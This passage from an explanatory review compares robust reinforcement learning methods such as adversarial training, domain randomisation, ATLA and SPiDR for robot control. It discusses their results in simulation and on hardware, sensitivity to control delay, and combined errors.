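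The settings fell into four levels of difficulty. For the walking and running robots, the mildest level multiplied gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the harshest by 0.6 or 1.4. Both the robust and the ordinary algorithms scored lower at the harshest level than at the mildest. The robust algorithms' lead was also smallest at the harshest level, at 5.1 points, compared with 10.3 at the mildest.

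Many robust methods add a component to an existing learner, and part of their lead comes from learners that were already strong. One group of robust methods, which learn a model of the environment from recorded data, scored 9.8 points above the average ordinary algorithm. They scored only 2.5 points above the same learner without the robust component, and the 95 per cent interval for that gain included zero.

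ATLA, which trains a policy against an adversary that falsifies its observations, used about 5 million training steps, while the ordinary PPO policy used 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA study had used it, but some of ATLA's gain may also come from the longer training.

All of these results for reinforcement-learned policies come from tests in the simulator used for training. The package includes several physics engines, but none of the experiments involve training a policy in one and testing it in another.

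### Adversaries or random parameters?

Chen and colleagues group RARL with domain randomisation because both train in a deliberately altered environment. As a group, the two methods scored 6.6 points higher than the ordinary versions of their learners (95 per cent interval 3.8 to 9.6), a moderate but fairly secure improvement. The paper reports RARL's separate scores only in plots, so its share of the gain is hard to state exactly.

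In a further set of 22 disturbances on Hopper, domain randomisation did best among the methods that learn by interaction when the physics changed or the controls lagged. A version of ATLA did best when the observations or actions were wrong. RARL led in none of these categories. Both leading methods also did best in some conditions they had not trained for. Domain randomisation had varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength, but not delay, and ATLA had trained against false observations, but not altered actions.

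This comparison does not settle whether random training is better than adversarial training. The winning version of domain randomisation used SAC, while the RARL versions used PPO and TRPO, and SAC generally scored higher than PPO on the walking and running tasks. Domain randomisation also varied the same three quantities during training that the main tests changed, although only within 10 per cent of their normal values. RARL's adversary on Hopper could only push the foot with up to 5 newtons of force. A fairer test would use the same learning algorithm for both methods and include errors that neither had trained on.

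RARL also needed more adjustment. On a car-racing task, the TRPO version trained the protagonist without an adversary for the first 300,000 steps. After that, it set the adversary's force to zero half the time and ran five blocks of protagonist updates for each block of adversary updates. These settings fit the earlier evidence that a strong adversary can prevent the protagonist from learning. Domain randomisation has no adversary to restrain, but it still needs a range for every parameter.

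The results of earlier comparisons depended on how success was measured. Tanabe and colleagues' search for the worst parameters usually beat domain randomisation in the worst case and lost to it on average. This is expected, because the search optimises worst-case performance and randomisation optimises average performance. Random draws seldom combine several extremes. If a robot fails only when ten independent parameters all fall in the worst tenth of their ranges, random draws will produce that case about once in ten billion episodes. An adversary controlling the same parameters could search for it directly.

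The methods also differ in what a policy with memory can learn. When parameters stay fixed for an episode, a policy can do better by inferring what kind of robot it is controlling. RARL's adversary can change its push at every step, so earlier pushes may not help the policy predict later ones. An adversary that chose the parameters once per episode, much as M2TD3 does, would search deliberately for difficult parameters while keeping them fixed long enough for the policy to learn about them.

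### Adversarially trained policies on hardware

Jian and colleagues tested their adversarially trained claw on a physical robot as well as in simulation. The claw had to turn an object with three arms by at least 180 degrees within 40 time steps. They trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on the robot without further training while software added errors to the joint commands. The adversary's strength during training was 0.6, on a scale where 1 equals the policy's own maximum action. They measured each success rate over 50 runs.

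| Error added to the joints | Strength | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 0.5 | 98% | 88% |
| Random | 0.8 | 94% | 82% |
| Random | 1.0 | 92% | 38% |
| Learned attack | 0.5 | 86% | 2% |
| Learned attack | 0.8 | 4% | 0% |
| Learned attack | 1.0 | 2% | 0% |

Jian and colleagues cite the figures for strength 0.8 when they describe the physical robot, but they do not label the table's results as hardware trials. They write that the real and simulated numbers differed slightly and followed the same trends. If the table's results do come from the robot, adversarial training helped a lot under the strongest random errors and protected the policy against learned attacks up to about the strength used in training, but hardly at all against stronger ones.

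The experiment is weaker evidence about the sim-to-real gap, because transfer was already easy on this task. Jian and colleagues describe the simulated and real set-ups as basically consistent, and both policies succeeded every time when no errors were added. The experiment tested whether the policy could withstand errors that the researchers deliberately added, which were the same kind they had added in training.

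In a second task, run only in simulation, one robot arm had to pick up a block while another got in its way. Against a trained opponent, the adversarially trained policy succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and the ordinary one about 30 per cent. The adversarially trained policy did slightly worse than the ordinary one when the second arm moved at random, so its advantage was specific to an opponent that was trying to stop it.

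Gu and colleagues' test of AR-A3C on a physical pendulum, described earlier, involved a more realistic unplanned change, because the added weights altered the pendulum itself. If the half-metre rod turns about one end, an 80-gram weight at the other end raises the torque from gravity by about 59 per cent and the moment of inertia by about 89 per cent. AR-A3C earned much higher reward than the other policy under these weights, so it tolerated a large change in the pendulum's dynamics. But the paper reports the results as curves without trial counts, and both policies had already trained on the hardware.

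The same study illustrates why researchers avoid training on hardware. After 300 episodes of training from scratch, the pendulum began to spin so violently that the team had to limit its speed. The motors overheated after half an hour and needed cooling packs.

These studies support adversarial training over ordinary training on a claw and a pendulum, and Peng's study supports domain randomisation over ordinary training on an arm. None of the three compares adversarial training with domain randomisation on the same robot, so they give no reason to prefer either method for hardware.

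### Why delay causes so much trouble

A controller that handles outside forces well can be especially sensitive to delay. The one-variable example from H-infinity control shows why. The controller applies $u=-kx$, and a larger gain $k$ gives more protection against steady pushes. If the control arrives $d$ steps late, the position follows

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,x_{t-d}$$

The controller now reacts to an earlier state of the system. With a large gain, it keeps correcting an error that it has already removed, which pushes the system past its target.

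| Gain and design | No delay | One step late | Two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618, no adversary | Settles | Settles | Swings forever |
| 0.758, moderate adversary | Settles | Settles | Swings grow |
| 1.000, strongest adversary | Settles in one step | Swings forever | Swings grow by 15% per step |

The controller that best resists pushes is the first to fail when its commands are delayed. A larger penalty on the adversary would lower the controller's gain, but this would help only by accident, because the design does not account for delay. The direct remedy is to include delay in training and give the policy its recent actions as input, as Peng and colleagues did, so that it can allow for commands that have not yet taken effect.

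In Peng's hardware trials, success on the real arm dropped from 89 per cent to 29 per cent in 17 trials when the team removed random timing from training, even though the random part had added an average of only 1 to 8 milliseconds to a normal step of 40. A policy trained with perfectly regular timing probably learns to depend on it.

Chen and colleagues found similar problems with legged robots in simulation. On Hopper, a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) reduced the score by about two thirds. They point out that a late correction makes a balancing robot fall but might only slow down another kind of robot.

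They also trained five kinds of policy for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and delayed its actions by 20 to 80 milliseconds. Under the two policies with the highest task scores, the robot stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. SPiDR did best under delay. It uses domain randomisation and adds a safety penalty wherever the randomised simulators predict different next states, so the policy avoids situations whose outcome depends on unknown physics.

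It is hard to tell how much of SPiDR's success came from this penalty. The ordinary policy trained without randomised delays, and Chen and colleagues give two conflicting lists of settings, so it is unclear whether the domain-randomised policy trained with them. Each method also had only three training runs. The test does show that a high score under other disturbances does not reliably predict survival under delay.

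A high success rate can also hide unsafe behaviour. In the same experiments, a simulated Franka arm had to open a drawer. Domain randomisation and SPiDR both succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes with physics outside the training ranges. But SPiDR stayed within the allowed strain on the joint limits in 84 per cent of episodes, and domain randomisation never did. A policy that forces the joints against their stops would soon damage a real arm.

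### Sensing, contact and combined errors

Peng and colleagues retrained the LSTM policy several times, leaving out one source of variation each time, and tested each version on the real arm.

| Left out of training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Varying mass of the arm's parts | 64% | 22 |
| Varying friction of the puck | 48% | 27 |
| Varying time between actions | 29% | 17 |
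| Sensor errors | 25% | 12 |

The two largest drops came from timing and sensor errors, whereas robust reinforcement learning studies usually vary mass or friction. The drop for the arm's mass was the smallest, and chance could explain some of it. Mass errors may matter less here because a separate controller moves each joint towards the policy's target angle, which corrects some of the error before the policy has to respond.

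Friction remained important because pushing depends on contact. The grip between puck and table can vary across the surface, and a small difference in where the arm touches the puck can change its direction. Randomizing a single friction coefficient models this only crudely, but it still nearly doubled the success rate, perhaps because the policy learned to track the puck and correct its path instead of relying on one accurate push.

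Errors can also be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. With a gain of 0.758, the controller from the table on delay still settles the position almost immediately if the motor is 40 per cent stronger than the model predicts. If the control arrives one step late, the position settles more slowly. With both errors, each swing is larger than the last, which testing one error at a time would not have revealed.

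Chen and colleagues tested combined changes on Hopper and on a simulated arm that pushes an object. They used a version of ATLA, the strongest method that learns by interaction, and RORL, the strongest that learns from recorded data. Both fell below half of their normal scores on both tasks, and the combined changes lowered scores more than any single one. Among single changes, altered physics did the most damage, followed by delay on Hopper and by moving the target on the arm task.

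These results don't show how a policy trained on all the changes together would have done, because both methods trained policies mainly to withstand false observations. The arm's test was also extreme. Chen and colleagues attribute its ranges to Peng's study, but they multiplied the mass of the arm's parts by 0.03 to 32, whereas Peng and colleagues used 0.25 to 4. They also raised joint damping to as much as 1,800 times the default, compared with 20 times in Peng's study. The Hopper test is more informative because its ranges are closer to realistic errors, with masses between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal.

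One response is to identify the errors that matter for a particular robot and train for them. Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, did this for robots that navigate around obstacles. They separately measured the effects of sensor noise, missed obstacles, delay and imperfect response to commands. After ordinary training in simulation, they trained the policy further with the mismatches they had identified.

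They also designed the policy's inputs to keep the gap between simulation and reality small. Software converts the camera or laser data into 144 distances to fixed obstacles, up to 4 metres away, and a list of the positions, speeds and sizes of moving ones. The policy receives these instead of raw camera images, which look different in simulation and reality. It also receives a short history of observations, which helps when some are late or missing. For example, if a robot and a pedestrian approach each other at a combined 3.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds makes the measured distance 0.7 metres too long. The policy cannot detect this from a single reading, but it can use a series of readings to tell how fast the distance is shrinking.

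Xu and colleagues ran the system on a four-rotor drone and a Unitree Go2 robot dog without further training on either. They report that it outperformed other learned systems among both fixed and moving obstacles, and roughly matched conventional planners among fixed ones. Their work complements RARL because it measures the likely errors first instead of relying on an adversary's pushes to represent them. Successful runs of a complete system are not enough to separate the effect of the extra training from that of the choice of inputs.

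Researchers have begun to apply the same tests to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Chen and colleagues tested one of these models, π0.5, on a simulated task in which two arms insert a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33 per cent under the strongest image blur. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance, so the size of a disturbance was a poor measure of its harm. The experiment covered one model and one task, and it scored the model by how closely it followed a recorded demonstration.
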